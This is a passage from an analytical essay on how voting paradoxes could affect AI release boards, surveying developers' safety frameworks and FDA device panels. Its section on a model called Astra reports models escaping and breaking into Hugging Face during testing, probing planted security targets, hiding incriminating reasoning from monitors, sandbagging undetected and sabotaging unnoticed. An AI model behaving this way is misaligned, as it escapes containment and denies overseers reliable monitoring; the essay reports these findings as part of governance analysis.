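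Baharav and colleagues extend the rule to criteria of unequal importance by counting each vote at the weight its voter gives to that criterion. Anscombe's paradox cannot occur if the winning sides have at least three-fourths of the total weight on average, whether the members share one set of weights or choose their own. The weighted share can be very different from the plain share of votes. In the earlier example where members 1 and 2 each failed the model on the criterion to which they gave 70 points, four of the six votes (67%) were passes, but they carried only 160 of the 300 points (53%).

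If the members all use the same set of weights, a stronger condition also prevents Ostrogorski's paradox. When each criterion has a majority of at least three-fourths, the package of majority findings cannot lose a vote to any other package, because a voter choosing between two packages considers only the criteria on which the packages differ, and the average majority on those criteria is still at least three-fourths.

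Another test is how much the members disagree with one another. As Constantinescu and Wattenhofer report, Laffond and Lainé showed that the paradox cannot occur if every pair of voters differs on less than √2 − 1, or about 41.4%, of the issues. Each pair of members could therefore differ on at most one of three criteria, or two of five. Members 1 and 2 in the five-by-three table differ on two of the three criteria, which is well over the limit.

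### When one failure is enough

All of these tests assume the most-criteria standard. Under the all-criteria standard, a board needs a higher share of passes to be safe.

With *k* criteria, a member who rejects the model has failed it on at least one, so at least 1/*k* of that member's votes are fails. If more than half of the members reject it, fails make up more than 1/(2*k*) of all the votes. A majority therefore cannot want to reject the model if the average share of passes is at least

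1 − 1/(2*k*).

This is a limiting case of the general rule, with β equal to one half and α approaching 1/*k* from below. The safe average is 75% for two criteria, 83.3% for three, 90% for five and 95% for ten.

Five members voting on three criteria cast 15 votes. If two are fails, 86.7% are passes, and the conflict can't occur because at most two members object. If three are fails, 80% are passes. The board would then reject the model in an overall vote if three different members cast the fails, but would vote 4–1 for release if one member cast them all. The average pass rate is therefore a cautious test, and any case it leaves open can be settled by checking the full table of votes.

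Under this standard, every extra criterion gives each member another possible reason to object. If the board adds criteria, an average margin that was large enough to rule out the conflict can become too small, even if the model passes every criterion as comfortably as before.

### The odds with independent votes

Kelly (1989), in *The Ostrogorski Paradox*, remarks that real votes almost never provide enough information to tell whether the paradox has occurred. Estimates of its frequency therefore come from models of how people vote. In the simplest model, each vote is independent and equally likely to be a pass or a fail.

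With five members, a criterion can pass with no fails in one way, with one fail in five ways and with two fails in ten ways, for a total of 16 ways. With three criteria, the gate rule therefore approves the model in 16³, or 4,096, equally likely tables of votes. Anscombe's paradox needs exactly six fails, two from each of three objectors and two on each criterion. There are ten ways to choose the objectors and six ways to give each of them a different criterion to pass, so the paradox occurs in 60 of these 4,096 tables, or 1.5%.

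The conflict under the all-criteria standard is easier to count by first counting the tables in which at least three members pass the model on every criterion. One table has no fails. If one member has fails, there are five choices for that member and seven possible sets of failed criteria, which gives 35 tables. If two members have fails, there are ten possible pairs and 49 combinations of failed criteria, which gives 490. The total is 526. The gate rule approves the model in 4,096 tables, and in the other 3,570 of them, or 87%, most members have failed the model on at least one criterion.

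If every vote were a coin toss, the board would approve only one model in eight, so assuming a higher chance of a pass is a better guide. The next table keeps the votes independent but varies the chance that each is a pass. The last two columns give the chance of each conflict, given that the gate rule has approved the model.

| Chance that a vote is a pass | Chance that the gate rule approves | Most members fail it on most criteria | Most members fail it on at least one criterion |
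|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 1.5% | 87% |
| 80% | 83.6% | 0.06% | 37.5% |
| 90% | 97.5% | 0.002% | 10% |

If four votes in five are passes, the Anscombe pattern occurs in about one in 1,600 approvals, while the doctrinal pattern occurs in more than a third of them. The Anscombe pattern is rarer because it needs six fails in the right places, while the doctrinal pattern needs only three.

Kelly's simulations agree with the count for coin tosses. For each combination of voter and issue numbers, Kelly drew 100,000 random sets of votes and checked whether a candidate who took the majority position on every issue would lose to one who took all the opposite positions. With an odd number of voters and of issues, this is Anscombe's paradox. With three issues, it happened in 1.5% of the draws for five voters, 3.0% for 11 and 3.6% for 21. It was less frequent with more issues. For five voters,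 it happened in 0.6% of the draws with five issues and 0.2% with seven. Kelly included draws in which the majority opposed some issues, but this doesn't change the frequency, because with coin tosses every combination of majority results is as likely as a majority in favor of every issue.

Other models also give low figures. Mbih and Valeu (2016) use coin tosses and also a model in which every way of dividing the voters among the possible ballots is equally likely, regardless of who casts which. Five voters can divide among the eight possible ballots on three issues in 792 ways, and the paradox occurs in eight of them, or 1%. For large electorates, *On the Probability of the Ostrogorski Paradox* finds that the probability of a strict form of the Ostrogorski paradox never reaches 2% with three issues and is close to zero with four, though it may not count the same events as Kelly. Ouambo Kamdem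 cites Mbih and Valeu's frequencies as evidence that Anscombe's paradox is "not an infrequent event". That seems too strong for a board of five, unless its members' opinions are much more patterned than independent votes would be.

Under the all-criteria standard, adding criteria makes the conflict more likely. If nine votes in ten are passes, about 10% of the models a five-member board approves on three criteria are ones that most of its members would reject. With five criteria, the figure is about 30%.

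### Larger groups

Christian List's *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (2001), revised in 2005 as *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions*, examines how the likelihood of the doctrinal paradox changes as a group grows. The paper assumes that each person has a fixed chance of accepting both of two conditions, only the first, only the second, or neither. When all four opinions are equally likely, the paradox occurs 9.4% of the time in a group of three and close to 25% of the time in a large group. These figures include cases in which a condition loses its vote. When both conditions pass, the paradox occurs 37.5% of the time in a group of three.

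In a large group, the share of people who accept each condition is usually close to each person's chance of accepting it. So if each person is more than 50% likely to accept each condition but less than 50% likely to accept both, the paradox becomes almost certain as the group grows. If the chances clearly don't fit that pattern, its probability falls toward zero. A small change in the chances can decide which happens. In two of List's cases, each person has a 20% chance of accepting only the first condition and a 20% chance of accepting only the second. The chance of accepting both is 49% in one case and 51% in the other. With 1,501 people, the paradox occurs 78% of the time in the first case and 22% of the time in the second. With 11 people, the figures are 36% and 34%. A release board is closer in size to the group of 11, so we can learn little about it from the results for very large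 groups.

List also considers people who judge each condition correctly with the same probability, above one half. If all *k* conditions are true, the chance that one person accepts all of them is that probability raised to the power *k*. If this chance is below one half, the paradox becomes almost certain in a large group. To avoid this, each person must be right more than 70.7% of the time with two conditions, 79.4% with three and 87.1% with five. If at least one condition is false, the paradox disappears in a large group, because most people correctly reject that condition.

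The threshold for three conditions helps explain the 37.5% in the earlier table. A member who passes a model on each of three criteria 80% of the time passes it on all three only 51.2% of the time, so an overall vote by such members is almost as likely to reject the model as to approve it.

### Shared evidence and specialists

Members of a release board read the same test results and discuss them, so their votes will not be independent. List notes that the results for large groups still hold under some kinds of dependence, but on a small board the kind of dependence matters a lot.

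Clear evidence makes members vote alike. Suppose that, on each of three criteria, there is an even chance that the results are so good that all five members pass the model. Otherwise, each member independently passes it with a probability of 60%. The average chance of a pass is still 80%, but the doctrinal pattern now occurs in about 19% of approvals, about half as often as with independent votes. Ouambo Kamdem proves that Anscombe's paradox cannot occur when the members cast three or fewer different sets of answers between them. A board split into three camps that each vote alike therefore can't produce Anscombe's paradox, however many members it has, but it can still produce the doctrinal paradox, which needs only three kinds of voter.

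Differences in strictness also make the conflict less likely, because they concentrate the fails among a few members. Suppose members 1 and 2 fail the model on all three criteria and the other three members pass it on all of them. The board casts nine passes and six fails, as in the five-by-three table, and each criterion again passes 3–2. But an overall vote now goes 3–2 for release, because only two members gave any fails.

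If members disagree only about strictness, neither conflict can occur. Suppose everyone ranks the safeguards in the same order, from strongest to weakest, and members differ only in how far down the list they are willing to pass the model. Anyone who passes the model on the weakest safeguard also passes it on all the others, so if that criterion wins a majority, the same majority wants to release the model. This is a special case of what Laffond and Lainé call single-switch preferences. Preferences are single-switch if the questions can be ordered, with yes and no swapped on some if necessary, so that each voter changes answer at most once down the list. Such preferences always exclude Anscombe's paradox, but they exclude the doctrinal paradox only in special cases like this one.

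The conflict therefore depends on members disagreeing about where the problem lies, which is likely on a board of specialists. A biologist who has spent years on pathogens knows which questions the biological tests left out, but may know the cyber safeguards only from a summary and see no reason to doubt them. The security expert is in the reverse position. If each specialist finds a problem in their own field and trusts the reports on the others, each criterion draws an objection only from the specialist in that field.

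Suppose five specialists vote on five criteria, one in each member's field.

| | Biological | Cyber | Misalignment | Privacy | Medical | Overall verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologist | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass | reject |
| Security expert | pass | fail | pass | pass | pass | reject |
| Alignment researcher | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass | reject |
| Privacy lawyer | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass | reject |
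| Physician | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail | reject |
| **Board** | **passes 4–1** | **passes 4–1** | **passes 4–1** | **passes 4–1** | **passes 4–1** | **rejects 5–0** |

Every criterion passes 4–1, yet all five members reject the model under the all-criteria standard. The tests for Anscombe's paradox don't detect this conflict. The average share of passes is 80%, above three-fourths, and any two members differ on only two of the five criteria, or 40%, just inside Laffond and Lainé's limit. Both tests correctly rule out Anscombe's paradox, since no member fails the model on most of the criteria. But with five criteria, the safe average under the all-criteria standard is 90%, higher than this board's 80%.

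The conflict can occur even when some specialists don't object. Suppose each of the five has an even chance of failing the model in their own field and always passes it in the other four. On average, 90% of votes are passes, and the gate rule approves every model because each criterion gets at least four of the five votes. Yet half of the time, at least three of the five members would reject the model. When votes were independent with the same average pass rate, the conflict affected about 30% of approvals.

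In practice, the outcome depends on who defers to whom. If the biologist's four colleagues accept the biologist's objection, the biological criterion fails 5–0 and the gate rule blocks the release. If they persuade the biologist instead, one fewer member votes against the model. The pattern in the table holds only if the specialists keep their objections without convincing anyone else. That could easily happen when an objection rests on experience that is hard to explain to outsiders, or when the board votes before discussing the evidence.

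## Who decides a release at AI developers, and whether anyone votes by criterion

The tables so far assume that a board votes on each criterion and that the results decide the release. None of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI has published a procedure that works this way. Most judge risks one category at a time but leave the decision to an executive, or to a committee whose voting rules are not public. A committee could still vote by criterion without telling outsiders, so a policy that doesn't mention voting leaves open whether members vote on each criterion, on the release as a whole or not at all.

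OpenAI's procedure deserves the closest look, because a trial and agreements with two state attorneys general have added to what the company publishes itself.

### OpenAI's advisory group and its chair

The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives three parties a role in release decisions. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the CEO or someone the CEO designates, decides whether to release the model. The board of directors may reverse that decision or order a different course.

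The advisory group works from two reports. The first covers what the model can do in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). The group decides whether the model has reached the High or Critical threshold in each area, or asks for more research. If the model has reached a threshold, the second report lists the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each, and the risk that remains. The group can then recommend release, request more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes.

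What a model needs depends on the areas in which it reaches the High threshold.

| Area in which the model is High | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | security controls; safeguards against misuse before external release |
| Cybersecurity | security controls; safeguards against misuse for external release; safeguards against misalignment for large-scale use inside the company |
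| AI self-improvement | security controls |

These requirements are much like the criteria of an imaginary release board. On paper, OpenAI judges them separately and treats each as necessary.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not prescribe a vote on its criteria. The chair of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) "makes any final decisions needed for the SAG". Leadership appoints the chair and the members, who serve one-year terms that it can renew. The framework does not specify a number of members, a quorum or a required majority. It also allows leadership to decide without the group, so members cannot hold up a release by withholding their recommendation.

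The written procedure therefore does not include either of the first two conditions for a real conflict. Members need not vote on each criterion, and if they did, the results would not bind the chair or the CEO. The conflict could still arise informally. Suppose the chair asks the members about each safeguard in turn, finds that most are satisfied every time, and recommends release on that basis. The chair has then applied the gate rule, though nobody adopted it. The CEO would receive a favorable recommendation with reasons, and might never learn that most of the group would have rejected the model as a whole. OpenAI commits to documenting the group's decision and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary, but the framework does not require a record of each member's view.

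Much would also depend on the level at which the chair took the poll. To show that safeguards against misuse suffice, OpenAI has to show that every plausible, known route to severe harm is addressed by at least one of three claims:

- the model will not give the help an attacker needs;
- monitoring will stop or catch the attacker in time;
- nobody with access to the model will use it that way.

Suppose three members are considering one such route. One trusts only the model's refusals, another only the monitoring and the third only the limits on access. If they vote on each safeguard separately, all three lose by 2 to 1, so the group treats the route as open even though every member thinks it is closed. Pettit described this version of the problem, in which a conclusion needs only one good reason. Here it leads the group to block a model that every member would accept. Voting on each route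 instead can lead the group to approve a model that most members would reject, as in the doctrinal paradox, because a model must be safe against every route.

Several passages call for broader judgment. Test results inform the finding that a model has reached a threshold, but that finding also "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI may also relax its safeguards in an area if another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. Before doing so, it must conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. A judgment about overall risk therefore helps determine whether the standard for a single criterion changes.

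### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the body above the CEO that most resembles a release board. The company's board created it in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board on critical safety decisions. After a 90-day review, OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee, as *An update on our safety & security practices* announced. The Decoder reported that senior management would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until its concerns were met.

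The committee's position changed again in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, controlled by a nonprofit now called the OpenAI Foundation. The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, describes the committee's powers in a September update on OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The committee oversees safety and security across the company and can require measures to reduce risk, including halting a release. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

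The exact limits of this authority are not public. The nonprofit's board set them out in a written resolution that OpenAI had not released by September, and the company has not explained what it counts as a safety and security issue. The *Preparedness Framework* does not clarify the limits either, because it predates the restructuring and still describes a committee of a single OpenAI board that reviews decisions and asks for reports.

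The committee has used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, testified in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. Not For Private Gain quotes a transcript in which Kolter recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, the committee asked for information before its final review, which also delayed the model. Kolter said that the company had not pushed back.

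This is the best evidence so far that a group of several people at OpenAI has held up a release. It also suggests that the group makes decisions about whole models, because a request for delay concerns a particular release, whatever the reasons for it. But Kolter did not say which models were involved, what the committee was worried about or how it reached agreement. Members may have voted on the delay, voted on separate risks first, or agreed in conversation. The Foundation is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware law by default treats the vote of a majority of the committee members present at a meeting as the committee's act. This rule determines how many votes a motion needs, but not whether the motion concerns biological safeguards or the release.

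The number of voting members is also uncertain. When the committee became independent in 2024, The Decoder listed four members: Kolter, Quora's chief executive Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, was joining its board and the committee. If the four from 2024 remain, the committee has five members, but the announcement names only Christiano and Kolter. The size matters a little because a group of five can produce Anscombe's paradox, but a group of four cannot without a tie-breaking vote.

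Christiano also became a non-voting observer on the company's own board, so the board evidently has voting members. By then, he was a senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the Foundation says he will recuse himself there from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the committee consists of part-time directors. They must rely heavily on what management tells them when deciding whether to overrule it, and that information will usually be sorted already under headings such as cyber misuse and misalignment. If members never see a combined assessment, they may end up reasoning by criterion even though they formally decide on the whole model.

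### The release of Astra

Astra strained OpenAI's framework in August and September 2026 because it was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical in any area, and the 2025 text has no safeguards for that level. Under that text, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified some. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, paused certain training for two weeks, and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It restarted a large training run on August 28. On September 1 it confirmed the Critical rating and judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release, and two days later it released the model. Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI improvised these safeguards when it needed them, although the framework was supposed to set the standard in advance. Constantin reported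 that OpenAI rewrote the framework after the preliminary finding about Astra and after other, unreleased OpenAI models escaped and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing.

On misuse, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On misalignment, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to get into those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

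OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra has more control over the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When researchers instructed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions.

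Under the 2025 framework, oversight is one of several claims that can show a model is safe against its own misalignment, and another is that the model's values are sound. Better alignment can therefore make up for weaker monitoring within a single criterion, whereas a board that made reliable monitoring of the model's reasoning a necessary criterion might have failed Astra. Whether Astra's alignment did make up for weaker monitoring was a matter of judgment, and neither announcement mentions who made that judgment, which committee met or whether anyone voted. OpenAI writes only that "we believe" the safeguards suffice. The Astra release is good evidence that OpenAI assembles its case by type of risk, but no evidence that anyone there votes by criterion.

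### Reviews and safety cases since September

OpenAI has since moved toward more formal reviews. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on September 28, 2026, argued that the company should require structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called that standard an aspiration and was working on a framework to codify its practices.

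OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that by November 18 it had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before external release. The main task is to contain the model during research, to test its alignment and monitor its behavior during internal use, and to prevent misuse and misalignment at scale after release.

A safety case could make the conflict between criteria and overall judgment easier to see, because its parts have to support one conclusion about the system. It does not remove the conflict, because reviewers can still either vote on the conclusion directly or vote on each supporting claim and accept the conclusion if all the claims pass. The second method is the same as the gate rule.

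The rewritten *Preparedness Framework* promised in August does not seem to have replaced the old one yet. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026), the safety documentation for a model family that followed Astra, still has a "Preparedness Assessment" chapter. It still assesses biological and chemical, cyber, and self-improvement capabilities separately, against thresholds named High and Critical.

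### What the law asks for

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, completed in July 2025, comes closest to requiring developers to judge both individual risks and the overall risk. It is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, developers should define tiers for each systemic risk, then determine whether each risk is acceptable and whether the overall systemic risk is. A developer that finds the risks unacceptable should not put the model on the market until it has reduced them.

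So a signatory cannot stop once every category has passed. Whoever makes the second determination should notice a case like the earlier one, in which six acceptable risks added up to an unacceptable total. But the Code does not say who should make either determination. A company can assign both to one executive, and then there is no group whose judgments could contradict each other. It can also meet the requirement with a few sentences, since the Code prescribes no formula for combining the risks.

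OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* follows the same pattern in less explicit language. OpenAI reviews the tiers for each of four categories: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It then documents why "the systemic risks stemming from the model" are acceptable, drawing on recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group. The plural "risks" leaves open whether anyone estimates the combined risk. OpenAI estimates both probability and severity for three of the categories, so it could try to add those risks together. Its methods for harmful manipulation are still exploratory, and it relies mainly on monitoring after release.

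According to the same document, OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence that it had, because it could not rule this out. A group that followed this practice would have trouble clearing a model by 3 votes to 2. If two experts think the model may have crossed the threshold, the group probably hasn't ruled it out.

The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversees systemic risk for Europe, so it is another group that could disagree with the rest. For details of who approves a deployment, the document refers back to the appendix of the *Preparedness Framework* that gives the chair and the CEO their powers.

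California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, mostly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they review risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model, and they can face penalties for not following it. The statute lets the company choose who makes that decision, so a developer could comply whether its chief executive decides alone or a nine-member board does.

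### The other developers

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists accountability among the elements the policies share. Accountability here means that developers intend to set up internal and external oversight to make sure they carry out their policies. Such oversight rarely comes with rules of procedure. The texts below date from 2025 unless otherwise noted, and companies revise them often.

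Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives the decision to two people, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of carrying out the policy. They determine whether the model has reached a capability threshold and whether the safeguards meet the required standard. If they decide to proceed, they inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors. A majority of two people is both of them, so if every criterion passes, each person has accepted every criterion, and the doctrinal paradox cannot occur. The February 2026 revision introduced regular risk reports, which include an assessment of overall risk.

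Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closest to the gate rule. It defines "critical capability levels" for several types of risk. If a model reaches any of these levels, a corporate governance body must find the safety case for each one adequate before the model can become generally available. The framework mentions several internal councils that may do this. If a single council votes by majority on each safety case separately and releases the model once all have passed, it is following the procedure in the five-by-three table. However, the published text does not list the councils' members or describe how they reach a finding. They may work by consensus, or a chair may decide, and different councils may handle different cases.

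Under Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, staff make a single recommendation, presenting the case that the safeguards have reduced the model's risk to low or medium, that its benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the company can deploy it in a secure and trustworthy way. The executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, decide whether to approve the recommendation. An officer who accepted every technical finding could still refuse, because weighing benefits against the remaining risk is an overall judgment.

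At Meta, senior leaders decide whether to release a model after a multidisciplinary review. The company's Frontier AI Framework, which is built around the outcomes a model could cause, sorts models into risk levels. Meta stops developing a model at the critical level and does not release one at the high level. Meta declined to sign the EU Code, so it has not committed under the Code to assess overall risk separately.

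xAI's Risk Management Framework relies more on measurement. For instance, it sets a limit of fewer than one answer in 20 on restricted queries about dangerous subjects, and a rate of dishonest answers below one half on a particular test. It also provides for risk owners, individuals who are responsible for particular risks. A test score needs no majority, and if a model has to meet every limit, the same scores cannot both pass and fail it. People still have to choose the tests and the limits, and a group could disagree about those.

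| Developer | Who decides on release | Are risks judged separately? | Who else has a role |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | CEO or a designated person | yes | advisory group recommends; nonprofit committee can halt a release |
| Anthropic | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer | yes | board and Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the decision |
| Google DeepMind | a corporate governance body | yes, for each critical capability level | several councils may take part |
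| Microsoft | executive officers or their delegates | yes, with an overall weighing of benefits and risk | staff make the recommendation |
| Meta | senior leaders | yes | specialists from several disciplines |
| xAI | not specified in detail | yes, partly by test scores | owners of particular risks |

None of the six frameworks prescribes a majority vote on each criterion. Google DeepMind's could most easily accommodate such votes, and it would be worth asking the company how its councils decide.

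### Approval by separate sign-offs

Large companies often approve a product by collecting signatures. Each specialist team signs off on the safeguards in its own field, and the release goes ahead once all have signed.

Sign-offs are much safer than majority votes when the person who knows most about a risk is the one who objects, because a sign-off gives that person a veto. If each of the five specialists in the earlier table had needed to sign for their own field, none would have signed.

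The protection fails when people doubt each other's work. Suppose three team leaders each think their own team's safeguards suffice and the other two teams' do not.

| | Biological | Cyber | Misalignment | Overall verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology lead | **pass** | fail | fail | reject |
| Security lead | fail | **pass** | fail | reject |
| Alignment lead | fail | fail | **pass** | reject |
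| **Majority vote** | **fails 2–1** | **fails 2–1** | **fails 2–1** | **rejects 3–0** |
| **Sign-offs** | **signed** | **signed** | **signed** | **release** |

Only the judgments in bold count toward the sign-offs, and all of them are favorable, so the model is released even though every leader would reject it and every criterion would lose a majority vote. The gate rule would have been safer here. How worrying this is depends on why the leaders doubt one another. Teams may be too generous about safeguards they built themselves, in which case the outsiders' six fails deserve attention. But it is right to ignore those fails if the outsiders don't understand the field.

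Separate teams can also leave nobody responsible for the total risk, which is a good reason for the Code's second determination.

### Approval in stages

A model must pass each of the reviews that OpenAI described in November before it reaches the next. By September, the company had introduced one such review for Astra, a "blocking alignment evaluation" that comes before staff can use the model. This is a sensible response to what happened with Hugging Face, because OpenAI's models did that damage during testing, so a vote on their release could not have prevented it.

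Some criteria naturally come up at different gates. For a model that is High in cybersecurity, the 2025 framework requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use, and safeguards against misuse for external release. A board of three that votes at both gates could pass the model each time even though two members think it fails a criterion, as in the two-criteria table earlier. At the first gate, one member might think the misalignment safeguards are inadequate and lose 2 to 1. Months later, that member might be satisfied with the misuse safeguards, while another member is not and also loses 2 to 1.

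The result depends on what the board asks at the second gate. If it treats alignment as settled and asks only about misuse, the earlier objector has to vote yes. If it asks whether to release the model, that member can raise the old objection again, and the board refuses by 2 to 1. One advantage of stages is that evidence accumulates between them. After several months of internal use, the objector may have seen enough good behavior to drop the objection, or bad behavior may have convinced the others to adopt it.

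If an evaluation automatically blocks any model that does not reach a required score, the group's opinions matter only when it sets that score or grants an exception.

### Feature by feature: the GPT-4 episode

A developer can also divide a release by feature. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviewed OpenAI's models before either company deployed them. In a March 2025 Wall Street Journal article about Altman's brief dismissal as chief executive, Keach Hagey described what happened when this board's approvals reached OpenAI's directors.

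In the winter of 2022, OpenAI's directors were considering three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Altman told them that the joint board had approved all three. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. Hagey also reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval, and that nobody had told the directors.

If this account is right, the joint board decided whether to approve each enhancement separately. That makes the episode the closest thing in the public record to an AI developer deciding a release piece by piece. A record of separate approvals can also be useful. Toner could compare this one with what Altman had said, and a single note that GPT-4 had "passed review" would not have shown the difference.

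According to Hagey, the directors received a false report of the joint board's decisions, and Microsoft went ahead in India without the joint board's approval. No voting rule prevents either problem. Two of the three enhancements had no approval, so this is not a case of separate votes approving something that most members would reject. Hagey does not say how the joint board reached its single approval. Its members may have voted on the enhancement as a whole, gone through a list of risks, or waited until nobody objected. The missing approvals were not necessarily refusals, since the board may not have finished its review.

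Features also differ from safety criteria in that one feature can undermine the reason for approving another, whereas whether cyber safeguards work does not usually depend on how the board judges biological ones. A board might accept a tool that lets the model act on a user's computer because the model reliably refuses harmful requests. It might also accept fine-tuning, which lets customers train the model further, because the model has few tools for doing harm. Customers with both could train away the refusals and then use the tool to do harm.

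The 2025 *Preparedness Framework* addresses part of this problem. It requires a new assessment if a significant change in deployment, such as fine-tuning or an important new feature, means that OpenAI's existing reports on the model no longer reasonably apply. This covers features that arrive one after another, but when several come up for approval on the same day, someone still has to assess them in combination.

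## What happens in bodies that do vote question by question

No AI developer has published safety board members' votes on individual criteria, so evidence must come from other fields. The closest match is the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) panels of outside experts on medical devices. Members vote on whether a device is safe, whether it is effective and whether its benefits outweigh its risks, then each member explains their votes. Courts and referendums provide a few more cases.

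### Three votes on a medical device

Before May 2010, FDA's device panels voted once, on whether the agency should approve the device. FDA's *Summary of Changes to CDRH's Advisory Committee Process* (2010) explains that a panel's discussion had not always matched its final vote. FDA replaced that vote with the three questions so that members would address the science they knew instead of regulatory matters they might not know. It also introduced an electronic ballot, which lets members vote without seeing their colleagues' votes.

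The questions about safety and effectiveness are much like two of a release board's criteria, and the third question is close to an overall vote. But the panel only advises FDA, which makes the decision. The patients who bear a device's risks also stand to benefit from it, so a panel has a reason to tolerate doubts that would be harder to excuse if the harm fell on bystanders.

FDA's *Circulatory System Devices Panel* (2023), the transcript of an August meeting, records every member's votes on a Medtronic device for high blood pressure. The device, Symplicity Spyral, uses a catheter in the kidney arteries to destroy nearby nerves. It met its main goal in a trial of patients who were off their medication, but not in a trial of patients who stayed on it.

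| Members | Safe? | Effective? | Do benefits outweigh risks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starling, Yeh, Bates, Damluji, Hirshfeld, Somberg | yes | yes | yes |
| Corriere | yes | yes | abstained |
| Allen, Lockhart, Saville, Wittes, Lewis, Nachman | yes | no | no |
| **Members' votes** | **13–0** | **7–6** | **6–6** |
| Lange (chair, votes only to break ties) | | | no |
| **Panel** | **yes** | **yes** | **no** |

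The device won a majority on both criteria and then lost the overall vote, but this was not the doctrinal paradox, which is the conflict a release board should worry about. Everyone found the device safe, so the seven members who found it effective, a majority of the 13, passed it on both criteria. If all the members had used the all-criteria standard, the device would have won the overall vote 7 to 6.

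Two people account for the difference. Matthew Corriere, a vascular surgeon, accepted both criteria but abstained on the third question because Medtronic wanted to offer the device to a very broad group of patients, and nobody knew which of them would benefit enough. The chair, Richard Lange, then broke the tie. According to FDA's *Summary Minutes Circulatory System Devices Panel Meeting* (2023), Lange would have voted yes on safety and no on effectiveness. His vote would have tied effectiveness 7–7, short of a majority. The mismatch exists partly because 13 people voted on effectiveness and 14 on benefits and risks.

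The first and third questions were also less distinct than they sound. Just before the vote, an FDA official read out the legal definition of "safe", under which a device is safe if its probable benefits to health outweigh its probable risks. By that definition, anyone who answered yes to the first question should also have answered yes to the third, but seven members did not. They seem to have used the everyday meaning of "safe" and asked only whether the device was likely to hurt anyone.

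Members' explanations show that a yes or no vote can leave out much of what a member thinks. Abdulla Damluji voted yes on effectiveness because the data did not show that the device was ineffective. Mark Lockhart also could not prove it ineffective, but voted no because the data did not show that it worked. They read the evidence in much the same way but disagreed about the burden of proof. John Somberg voted yes on the assumption that FDA would narrow the group of patients, and Benjamin Saville said that such a change could turn a no on effectiveness into a yes. Eric Bates voted yes on all three questions, which an AI release board would have counted as support for release, but he described this as a vote for more research, "not to release this to the general public".

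FDA approved the device that November.

### Approving a product that fails a criterion

In several other meetings, the mismatch ran in the opposite direction, and a product failed one criterion but won the overall vote. Healio's *FDA advisory panel voted in favor of approval of MitraClip* (2013) reports a panel's votes on a clip for leaking heart valves. BioSpace's *FDA Panel Mixed On EnteroMedics's Implanted Weight-Loss Device* (2014) gives the manufacturer's account of the votes on an obesity implant that blocks nerve signals. Healio (2016) reports a drug committee's votes on the antibiotic solithromycin.

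| Product | Votes on the criteria | Benefits outweigh risks | Most members who could have passed it on both criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| MitraClip | safe 8–0; effective 4–4, and the chair voted no | 5–3 | 4 of 8 |
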